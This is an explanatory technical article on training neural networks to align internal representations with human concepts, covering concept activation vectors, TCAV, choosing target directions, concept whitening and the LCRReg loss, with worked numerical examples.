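# Training neural networks to align their internal representations with human concepts: concept losses and their effect on interpretability and accuracy

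## What is a concept direction, and why train a network to use one?

Concept training trains a neural network to give correct answers and to align its internal activity with concepts, which are properties people can name. A concept might be the stripes on a zebra or a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) in a photograph of the retina. To encourage this alignment, researchers add a term called the concept loss to the training objective. They hope people can then understand what the network computes and stop it from relying on the wrong features of its input. But the network may look better organised while computing its answers much as before, and the added term may reduce accuracy.

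### Activations and latent space

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights that connect the units, in many small steps, to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones.

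A layer of 512 units turns every image into a list of 512 numbers, its activation vector. This vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's latent space, where inputs that produce similar activations lie close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single point as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once. Ordinary training does not label any of these directions with a word.

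Concept methods also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in latent space, so that stripes push the activation vector the same way in every image. This is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and whether a concept appears to be a direction can depend a good deal on how it is worded. In one of the survey's examples, linear classifiers were applied to the activations of a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They could recover whether a disc was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time, but whether it was "mine" or "yours"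 99% of the time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for current language models, but that a direction is an adequate approximation for some concepts.

The same concept can look completely different in different kinds of images. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 image networks on concepts such as the step from two to three, which they showed as dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Every network had a consistent direction for that step within each kind of image, but the direction carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of comparisons. For the change from dry to wet, it carried over in 18.3%. For now, a direction estimated from photographs of wet streets may not represent wetness in general. Networks with more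 consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to share them more across kinds, so this may improve as image networks do.

### From examples to a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method that most later work starts from. An analyst collects a concept set, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs, then runs both through the trained network. At a chosen layer, the analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activation vectors. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to it that points toward the concept examples. Thirty pictures per concept were sometimes enough. Other methods can give different directions for the same concept.

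Suppose a layer has two units with activations a and b. Two striped images give (3, 4) and (6, 0), and two plain images give (3, 0) and (0, 4). Neither unit alone separates the groups, since a = 3 and b = 4 each occur in both. The line 0.8a + 0.6b = 3.6 separates them with the widest possible margin, and its unit normal, v = (0.8, 0.6), is the CAV for "striped". The projection onto v is 4.8 for both striped images and 2.4 for both plain ones.

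The CAV locates stripes in latent space. Whether the zebra logit depends on them is a separate matter, and for that Kim and colleagues use concept sensitivity: the rate at which the logit changes as the activation vector moves a very small distance along the CAV. In calculus this is a directional derivative. If h is the function that later layers compute from the activations, then

S = ∇h · v

where ∇h, the gradient, lists how fast h rises with each activation. Let the zebra logit in the example be h(a, b) = 4a − a²/2 + 2b. Its gradient is (4 − a, 2), so S = 0.8(4 − a) + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 − 0.8a. Four zebra photographs with activations (3, 4), (4, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 1) have sensitivities of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4. More stripes would raise the zebra logit for three of them and lower it for the fourth.

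The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It ignores the size of each sensitivity, so 0.001 counts as much as 2.0. A derivative also holds only for a very small step, so Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and measure how much the output changes. The derivative and the measured change can differ in sign. For the photograph at (5, 3), the derivative is positive, but a step of length 2.5 leads to (7, 4.5) and lowers the logit from 13.5 to 12.5.

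Any two groups of pictures yield a CAV, even two random groups. Kim and colleagues therefore refit each CAV many times (typically 500) against different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. A CAV that passes this test can still represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by closeness to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the pictures that defined the concept included suits.

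### Why inspection after training may fall short

None of this changes the network, but inspection alone can be useful. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into them, then removed the captions to see how far accuracy depended on the image itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV scores suggested this was likely because the "mild" output was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that belongs to a more severe grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. Concept training is meant to allow this kind of correction, which TCAV cannot make.

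Inspecting a trained network with a CAV can also be misleading. A CAV is informative only if the examples of a concept lie together in latent space, on one side of a flat boundary, and ordinary training does nothing to put them there. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) argue for intervening during training for this reason in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Information about a concept may be scattered over many units. Or the activations may form a long, thin cloud, in which case the directions from the origin toward two unrelated concepts nearly coincide, and the output looks about equally sensitive to both.

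A probe, a classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, may do so perfectly even if the concept plays no part in the network's prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can pick up information "left over" from earlier processing that later layers never access. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, which they had trained to count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch that contained an object with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count left the prediction unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from these patches, but replacing their activations changed the prediction. The experiment used one small network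 and artificial images of squares and rectangles, but it shows that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a network uses a concept.

### Adding concepts to the loss

Chen and colleagues state the alternative as a pair of goals for the same training run: the network should predict labels accurately, and examples of each concept should score high on an axis reserved for that concept. In its general form, concept training minimises

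total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

where the task loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers and λ is a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose an update would raise the task loss from 0.30 to 0.32 and cut the concept loss from 0.50 to 0.10. With λ = 0.01 the total goes up, from 0.305 to 0.321, and training has no reason to make the change. With λ = 0.1 it goes down, from 0.35 to 0.33, and the network gives up a little accuracy for a lot of alignment. In practice a network may have room to satisfy both terms, so a cost in accuracy is possible without being inevitable.

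The concept loss can act on the activations themselves. In the two-unit example, the stripe direction (0.8, 0.6) is split across both units. A developer who wants the first unit alone to represent stripes could penalise one minus the cosine between the stripe direction and that unit's axis (1, 0). The cosine is 0.8, so the penalty starts at 0.2 and reaches zero once stripes raise only the first unit's activation.

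The loss can instead act on the output's sensitivity to a concept. If stripes should be irrelevant, the developer penalises the square of S, which is 4 for the photograph at (3, 4). Driving S to zero makes the logit locally insensitive to stripes, though they can still be read from the activations. Reversing the sign of the penalty encourages the output to depend on a concept, which is closest to what the eye doctor wanted.

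The developer can also build a concept bottleneck model, in which each unit of one layer predicts a concept and the network computes the label from those units only. The input can affect the label only through these units, so this design looks like the safest of these options, but the guarantee weakens if the units encode anything besides their concepts.

### Faithfulness, shortcuts and leakage

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a reason that had no part in the forecast, and they suggest this may be the worst case of all. An explanation can also help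 its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, but the highlighting would not show how the system works.

This confusion is easy to make about a network with concepts built in, because it looks interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must pass the same tests as any other explanation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *FaCT* that concept explanations extracted after training are not always faithful, but it doesn't follow that built-in ones are.

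A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once the network is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the fault, because its cows stand on grass too.

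Leakage is information in a concept's activation that helps the task but is not about the concept. Imagine a teacher who may report only a punctuality mark from 0 to 100 for each pupil, and who nudges the mark up for the clever ones. A reader who works out the habit can predict exam results from "punctuality". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task by an inequality,

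I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), Y is the label, C the true concept and Ĉ the network's version of it. The network's "striped" reveals more about the label than real stripes could. The same work also counts it as leakage when one concept's activation carries extra information about another concept.

A network's concept predictions can carry extra information about a task even if the network was never trained on that task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports a network trained only to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a "4" and the probability that it was a "5". A second model used those two probabilities to tell odd digits from even ones, and it did far better than the true answers to "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" would have allowed. A probability reflects how far an image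 lies from the boundary of the concept, and that distance differs between, say, a 9 and a 1.

### What this has to do with oversight

People who must decide whether to trust an AI system can rarely check its answers one by one, so they look for evidence about how it reaches them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide this kind of spurious correlation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that leakage similarly obscures a model's reasoning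 from human overseers, and that more leakage obscures it more.

Overseers of language models would like to monitor concepts such as truthfulness. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's activations down into about 16,000 features. Of the 100 features that the probe's direction weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The result covers one probe on one narrow task. Still, it suggests that a concept loss for this kind of monitor would have to make the model's output depend on what the overseer can read. If the loss only made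 the concept easier to read, overseers would be more reassured by the monitor without learning more from it.

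## How is the target direction chosen?

If a concept loss uses the wrong target direction, training can reduce the loss to zero while the network keeps using the concept as before. The usual choice is the concept activation vector (CAV) of Kim and colleagues, which is perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier trained to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. Even if the classifier separates them perfectly, the CAV may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. This can happen in a layer with only two units.

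### Separating is different from pointing

In a two-unit example, the first unit computes a1 = c + n and the second computes a2 = n, where c is the concept (1 if present, 0 if absent) and n is noise, meaning anything in the image unrelated to the concept. Two images without the concept, with n = 0 and n = 2, give activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Two images with the concept and the same noise values give (1, 0) and (3, 2). Subtracting a2 from a1 cancels the noise and leaves c, so the direction (1, −1) separates the two groups perfectly, and a widest-margin classifier finds it. However, adding the concept to an image raises a1 by one and leaves a2 unchanged, so it moves the activations along (1, 0).

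Suppose a developer wants the output to ignore the concept and penalises its sensitivity to (1, −1). The output a1 + a2 has gradient (1, 1), so its sensitivity to that direction is 1 − 1 = 0 and the penalty is zero. But a1 + a2 = c + 2n, so adding the concept still raises the output by one. A penalty on sensitivity to (1, 0) would be nonzero for this output. It is zero only for linear outputs that are multiples of a2, which contain no c.

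The angle between the two directions limits how much a penalty can miss. If their cosine is ρ, an output with no sensitivity to the penalised direction can still have a sensitivity to the true one of up to

√(1 − ρ²) × the length of its gradient

In the example, ρ is 0.71 and a1 + a2 reaches the limit. The factor is 0.44 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.8 at ρ = 0.6. These are worst cases, but the task loss can push training toward them if the concept is a shortcut.

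The example is not a freak case. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, keep the concept along (1, 0) and add two kinds of noise: one that both units share, in proportions set by an angle τ, and one of variance σ² that is independent in each unit. Among weight vectors that keep the group averages equally far apart, the least noisy is proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

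and they prove that logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, the widest-margin classifiers) favour less noisy vectors. At τ = 45° with almost no independent noise, this gives (1, −1) again. With σ² = 0.5 it gives (1, −0.5). The concept has the same effect on the activations in both cases, and only the noise has changed.

The scale of each unit's activations also affects how closely the classifier's direction matches the concept's. If one unit's activations become ten times larger, so does the concept's effect on that unit, but logistic regression without a penalty on its weights compensates by dividing that unit's weight by ten. If a concept raises two units equally and the classifier weights them equally, rescaling one unit this way lowers the cosine between the concept's direction and the classifier's from 1 to 0.2. Putting all units on a common scale first helps, though Pahde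 and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

Even without these problems, a range of directions can separate the examples well. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated a CAV in two and three dimensions and found that the classification loss stayed low over a fairly wide range of angles. Walker instead paired activations that face each other across the boundary between two concepts, then fitted a vector to the directions that join them. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, these vectors raised the target digit's logit more than CAVs did in almost every case, but this is weak evidence that they would do so in larger networks.

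### Estimating what the concept does to the activations

A simple way round the problem is to ask how the activations vary with the concept label. Let t be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for examples without it. Then

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where cov(a, t) lists the covariance of each unit's activation with the label. For yes-or-no labels, h is just the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it. In the four-image example the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so h = (1, 0), the right answer. The noise cancels because it is equally common in both groups. Pahde and colleagues call h a pattern-CAV. It also goes by the name signal-CAV, sometimes without the division, which affects only its length.

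The classifier's direction still has a use. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that each concept needs two directions, one that writes it into the activations and one that reads it out. They model an activation vector as

x = αs + βd

where α is the strength of the concept, s the direction that writes it, and d a distracting direction with a random strength β. A vector w reads α exactly if w · d = 0 and w · s = 1. In the example s is (1, 0), d is (1, 1) and w is (1, −1). Projecting an image onto s gives c + n, a noisy reading of the concept, while projecting it onto w gives c.

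The right estimator therefore depends on the loss. A loss that limits the concept's effect on the output needs the writing direction, which the covariance estimates better. A system that only has to detect the concept needs the reading direction, so Pahde and colleagues suggest classifier-based CAVs for concept bottleneck models built on top of an already trained network. The final classifier in these models can tolerate a skewed direction but needs accurate information about whether the concept is present.

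Many concepts come in degrees. A regression concept vector therefore replaces the yes-or-no label with a score. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of a retinal photograph that a type of lesion covers as the score. A regression concept vector uses more information than a plain CAV, but it still fits weights that predict the score from the activations, so it can pick up distracting noise as a plain CAV can. The covariance formula also accepts scores.

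Concept activation regions use a classifier with a curved boundary rather than a flat one, for concepts whose examples no plane can separate from the rest. The perpendicular to a curved boundary changes from place to place, so there is no longer a single target direction, and a loss has to use an activation's distance from the boundary instead.

In concept whitening, the method of Chen and colleagues, the developer reserves an axis for each concept before training, so there is no need to estimate a direction. The examples still determine what each axis represents after training.

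### Testing a direction against a known change

Nobody knows the true direction of "striped" in a real network, but an artificial concept is easier to check. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, added an artefact to images and recorded how the activations changed. If x is an image and x̃ the same image with the artefact, the change is Δa(x) = a(x̃) − a(x). They compared its average over all images, written Δ̄, with the estimated direction h:

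alignment = (h · Δ̄) / (‖h‖ ‖Δ̄‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between them, so a value of 1 means the CAV points in exactly the direction that the artefact moves the average activation.

The experiments used three datasets, each with a different artefact. In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, the artefact was a text message hidden in the last bits of the pixel values, where people can hardly see it. In hand X-rays labelled with the child's bone age, it was extra brightness. In ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, it was a printed timestamp. The networks were three standard image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and the CAVs came from the last convolutional layer.

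For VGG-16, signal-CAVs had an overall alignment above 90% (an error of under 26 degrees), while CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression had less than 60% (an error of over 53 degrees). The other two networks showed a similar pattern. Alignment with the change in individual images was lower for every method, partly because some images hardly changed, such as when a black timestamp was placed on a dark background.

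The test somewhat favours signal-CAVs. A signal-CAV is the difference between average activations with and without the artefact, and the test compares it with the average difference between versions of the same image with and without the artefact. If the artefact appears in a random subset of the images, the two should agree given enough images. The high score for signal-CAVs is therefore less surprising than the low score for popular classifiers, which shows how far a classifier's direction can be from the right one even when the artefact is simple and its labels are perfect. Dreyer and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the pixels that each CAV responded to, but these would not have revealed the error, because in these three datasets they looked equally sensible for every method.

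Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, with a timestamp on the skin images and a third dataset of synthetic birds. In every layer, the SVM separated the examples better, but the pattern-CAV was closer to the correct direction. They also used the birds to check sensitivity scores, because each class differed from the others in exactly one body part, such as the wing, and the network had to use that part to classify them. With pattern-CAVs, TCAV gave these parts the maximum score in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while with classifier-based CAVs it understated the network's dependence on them. In ResNet-18, every method gave the maximum score.

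The choice of direction also affects training. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin images in which a timestamp marked some of the melanomas, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV. They used an attribution method, which divides the network's output among the pixels, to measure the timestamp's share of the prediction. In VGG-16 this share was 0.62 without the penalty, between 0.54 and 0.60 with the four classifier-based CAVs, and 0.26 with the pattern-CAV. For real sticking plasters in the photographs, the corresponding shares were 0.51, 0.43 to 0.50, and 0.31. In ResNet-18 none of the CAVs changed the share much. When ResNet-18 estimated bone age from X-rays that all carried the artefact, its accuracy was 0.74 after correction with the logistic-regression CAV and 0.67 with the pattern-CAV. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals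 may have been correlated with the artefact's direction.

### Choosing the examples

The covariance cancels noise only if the noise is unrelated to the concept in the concept set. Suppose the examples with the concept are (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 2), and those without it are (0, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). High noise now occurs more often with the concept, and the difference between the averages is (1.67, 0.67) instead of (1, 0). If the noise is brightness, a loss aimed at this direction acts partly on brightness.

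Correlations in the network's own training data can have a similar effect. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show this in *Explaining Explainability* using Elements, a synthetic dataset of small shapes whose colour, shape and texture they control. When every combination was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two CAVs became somewhat similar. When red and triangle occurred only together, the CAVs were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's CAV. The CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". A loss that moves activations toward such a CAV will also move them away from the other colours.

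They then tested a class defined only as "striped triangles". The TCAV score for red was high in the network whose data had no red shapes other than triangles. Because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, they conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the score was misleading. This seems plausible, but perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. Red reliably indicated a triangle in this dataset, so it could have raised the logit a little without causing any mistakes.

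The examples without the concept matter as much as those with it. Kim and colleagues used random photographs, which works well enough for stripes but can fail badly for medical signs. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and estimated CAVs for the signs dermatologists look for, with 70 images per concept. With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers behind the CAVs were right only 50 to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Negatives that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to 60 to 75%. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, accuracy was 80 to 90%. At least in this network, it would have been easier to aim a loss at these artefacts than at the signs a doctor would want the network to use.

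Developers can also make the examples themselves. Corbetta and colleagues start with healthy retinal photographs and a small number of images in which experts have outlined the lesions. They cut out the lesions and paste them onto a healthy image to make a positive example. For the matching negative, they paste patches of healthy tissue from another image onto the same background. Both versions have visible seams, so the direction is less likely to represent "edited image". The shared background also cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Adding more patches makes the concept stand out more but the picture look less natural. This method needs few annotations and can separate lesions that usually occur together, but a direction estimated from pasted lesions may not carry over to real ones, as happened with most of Sonthalia and colleagues' directions for wetness.

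A direction can also encode a concept's position. A convolutional layer keeps separate activations for each region of the image, so a CAV can have large weights in some regions and almost none in others. When Nicolson and colleagues estimated a CAV from stripes on the left of the image, its weights were concentrated on the left. In a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores for left-hand stripes were high, while those for right-hand stripes often did not differ significantly from scores for random directions. They recommend plotting the size of the CAV's weights at each position to check for this dependence. If a timestamp is always in the same corner of the images used to estimate its CAV, a loss based on that CAV could miss timestamps elsewhere. Dreyer and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only each filter's highest activation across the image,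 so the CAV has no separate weights for different regions.

### Choosing the layer

The direction for a concept in one layer does not determine its direction in the next. Let f be the function that turns the first layer's activations into the second's. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions v1 and v2 consistent if adding v1 before f has the same effect as adding v2 after it:

f(a1 + v1) = f(a1) + v2

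where a1 is now the whole activation vector of the first layer. They prove that this can hold for every input only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step of v1, which is unlikely in a real network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs for "striped" in neighbouring layers matched better than random ones but were not consistent. Even when they optimised the second vector to match the first, an error remained.

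Disagreement between layers can reverse a conclusion. In one network trained on Elements, the TCAV scores for one layer suggested that a cross made the class "solid red squares" more likely, while those for the next layer suggested that it made the class less likely, although both layers encoded shape well. To see how common this is, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0 (the layers split evenly on the direction of the effect) to 1 (all agree). The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of the pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less. They advise estimating CAVs in several layers. In concept training, a developer should also check whether correcting one layer has had the intended effect in others.

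*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) combines the CAVs from all layers into a single one. The method compresses each layer's CAV to a common size, trains a second network to make the versions of one concept more similar, and merges them into a vector that can be translated back into each layer. The TCAV scores then vary much less between layers. But the training objective includes reducing this variation, so the agreement is weak evidence that the merged direction is more accurate. If the layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, merging could also hide real differences between them.

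### When the network changes

A direction describes the network as it was when the direction was estimated. If training later changes that layer or any layer below it, the same images produce different activations and the direction becomes outdated. In the two-unit example, training could swap the roles of the units, so that a1 = n and a2 = c + n. The concept would then move activations along (0, 1), and a penalty on the old direction, (1, 0), would not limit how much the network depends on the concept. A single update causes a much smaller change, but the changes accumulate during training.

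Dreyer and colleagues keep the CAV as accurate as it was at the start of training by freezing the layer in which they estimate it and every layer below. This suits a loss that changes how the output depends on a concept, but it rules out losses meant to rearrange the activations in the frozen layers.

The alternative is to pass the concept set through the network again every so often and recompute the direction. According to Corbetta and colleagues, recomputing after every pass through the training data keeps the direction current, but it takes computing time and can make training unstable because the target keeps moving. Computing it once is stable, but the loss may end up using an outdated direction. On Elements, a single computation at the start worked best. That run began with a pretrained ResNet-18 and used a very small learning rate on 300 images for 20 epochs, so the direction may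 hardly have had time to drift. Recomputing could easily work better in a longer run, or in one that starts from random weights.

A developer can also average successive estimates, for instance with

v_new = 0.9 × v_old + 0.1 × v_latest

which smooths out random variation between them. The average lags behind the network, however. After ten updates, the starting direction still has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the units really had swapped roles, the average would spend a long time between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a penalty on it would miss part of the concept's effect throughout. Taking the direction from a separate teacher network with fixed weights gives a stable target, but the network in training must then learn to represent the concept in a compatible way.

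## How does a loss move activations toward a concept direction?

After finding a concept's direction, a developer must choose which images' activations training should move toward it, and this choice determines much of what the method can achieve. Concept whitening (Chen et al.) uses each concept's set of images to rotate the axes of latent space. LCRReg (Corbetta et al.) moves the activations of every training image, whether or not the image shows the concept. Concept anchoring moves the activations of only the few images with a concept label.

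### Concept whitening

Most image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each unit's activations so that they have a mean of zero and a standard spread. Chen and colleagues replace one of these layers with a module that also removes the correlations between units. If μ is the mean activation vector and Σ the covariance matrix, the module computes

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

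Whitening rescales activations so that they have the same spread in every direction. Suppose pictures of airplanes give activations (4, 2), pictures of beds give (2, 4), and other pictures give (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). These points form a long, thin cloud, and the cosine between the airplane and bed directions is 0.8, although airplanes and beds have little in common. The standard deviation is 4.24 along the cloud and 1.41 across it. Whitening divides the component in each of these directions by its standard deviation, which moves the airplanes to (1.41, 0) and the beds to (0, 1.41) and reduces the cosine to zero.

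A whitened cloud stays whitened however one rotates it, so there are many valid choices of W. A different one would have put the airplanes at (1, 1) and the beds at (−1, 1), where both units respond to airplanes equally. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to match axes to concepts. They look for an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) whose first k columns q₁, …, qₖ are the axes reserved for the k concepts, and they maximise

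Σⱼ average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j, subject to QᵀQ = I

With the airplanes at (1, 1) and the beds at (−1, 1), the original axes give a total of 1 + 1 = 2. Turning the axes by 45 degrees raises the total to 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, the highest possible value. If the axes didn't have to keep their length and stay perpendicular, training could raise the total indefinitely by lengthening them, or could give two concepts the same axis.

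Training alternates between this objective and the task instead of adding them together. For the task, it holds Q fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the other layers, then updates running averages of μ and W. After every 20 such steps, it holds everything else fixed and updates Q with a batch from each concept set. An ordinary gradient step would leave Q slightly out of square, so the update is

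Q ← (I + ηA/2)⁻¹ (I − ηA/2) Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

Here G is the gradient averaged over recent batches, and η is the step size. Transposing A only changes its sign, so the matrix multiplying Q is a rotation. Chen and colleagues found no significant slowdown in training.

In this procedure, the concept examples never directly change the weights that compute the activations. They only rotate the axes, which cannot change the angle between two concepts. If concepts end up further apart, this must come from whitening and from how the task loss trains the network around it.

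In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, Chen and colleagues found that concept whitening lowered the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts from about 0.74 to 0.05. The ratio of this similarity to the average similarity within concepts fell from 0.94 to 0.35. They also trained a network without whitening but with an auxiliary loss that classified the concepts from the first few units. Its similarity between different concepts was still about 0.74, and its ratio was 0.85. A loss that makes concepts easy to tell apart can therefore leave their directions close together.

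To test whether an axis represents its concept, Chen and colleagues ranked held-out pictures by their activation on it. They measured purity by AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept ranks above a random picture of something else. The pictures were crops of objects from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. The whitened axes generally scored higher than CAVs and the best single filter in an ordinary network. However, the test put the CAVs at some disadvantage, because their classifiers had learned to separate each concept from random pictures of scenes, whereas the test used crops of the 79 other kinds of object. The whitened network had trained on six other kinds of object alongside each concept.

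What an axis represents also depends on the layer. In the sixteenth layer, the pictures with the highest activations on the "airplane" axis showed airplanes. In the second layer, they mostly showed white or grey things on a blue background, and the top pictures on the "bed" axis had warm colours. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, and lower in later ones. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to find the simple features that stand in for a concept early in the network, which seems right. But the name "airplane" is misleading in the second layer, because the axis there detects blue rather than airplanes.

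Chen and colleagues separately tested whether the output depends on an axis, which purity does not measure. They shuffled one axis's activations among the test images and divided the new loss by the old one, so a score of 1 means the shuffling made no difference. Shuffling the airplane axis left the loss for "bedroom" almost unchanged but raised the loss for "airfield" considerably, so the classifier was using information on that axis. It may also have used information about airplanes on other axes, which this test would not detect.

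Inserting the module changed accuracy little. Chen and colleagues added it to trained networks, then trained them for one more pass through Places365, a large dataset of scenes, using three randomly chosen concepts in each run. Averaged over five runs and several layers, accuracy went from 53.6% to 53.3% in VGG-16, from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet-18, from 54.7% to 54.9% in ResNet-50, and from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet-161. Three concepts are few for networks this large, though Chen and colleagues report that accuracy also changed little with other numbers of concepts.

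The results were similar with 9,058 images of skin lesions, where the task was to recognise malignant ones. The concepts were "patient under 20" and "lesion at least 10 mm across", because the dataset recorded both. A photograph of a lesion doesn't show the patient's age, so the "under 20" axis can only represent visible features that correlate with being under 20 in this dataset.

The requirement that all units be uncorrelated may also be too strict. Airplanes and sky usually appear together, so a layer that must represent them as uncorrelated has to discard or rearrange information about that relationship. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlations within groups of related concepts and removing them only between groups.

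### LCRReg

Concept whitening rotates the latent space, but the concept examples do not train the layers below. Corbetta and colleagues add a penalty that trains these layers. The penalty uses latent concept representations (LCRs), their general name for CAVs and similar targets. They designed the method for medical datasets, where training images rarely have concept labels. They get the concept directions from a small, separate set of concept examples, then apply the penalty to all training images.

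Let a be an image's activation vector, and â its projection onto the subspace that the concept directions span. The main version of the loss is the cosine distance between them:

loss = 1 − (a · â) / (‖a‖ ‖â‖)

For the activation (3, 4) and a single concept direction (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0). The dot product of the activation and its projection is 9 and their lengths are 5 and 3, so the loss is 1 − 9/15 = 0.4. The loss depends only on the angle between them, so (30, 40) also gives 0.4 and the network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking its activations. Corbetta and colleagues chose the cosine because penalising the distance to the subspace tends to drive activations toward zero.

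The activation (−3, 4) lies on the opposite side. Its projection is (−3, 0), the dot product is again 9, and the loss is again 0.4. With one concept, the formula reduces to one minus the absolute value of the cosine, so it does not distinguish a concept's presence from its absence. If an activation is slightly on the wrong side, such as (−0.1, 4), moving it further to that side can lower the loss. Only the task loss trains the network to put diseased retinas on one side and healthy ones on the other.

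The loss can apply to healthy and diseased images alike, so it needs no concept labels. It pushes the network to stop using directions outside the subspace, where a shortcut may well lie. But the formula doesn't stop the network from moving the shortcut into the subspace. If every image with a hospital's marker had the activation (3, 0) and every image without it had (−3, 0), the loss would be zero even though the supposed concept direction encoded the marker.

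The constraint is even looser with several concepts. If the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the loss is zero anywhere in the plane they span, so the network can mix the concepts without penalty, as in (1, −1, 0). With each additional independent direction, the loss penalises one fewer dimension of the latent space.

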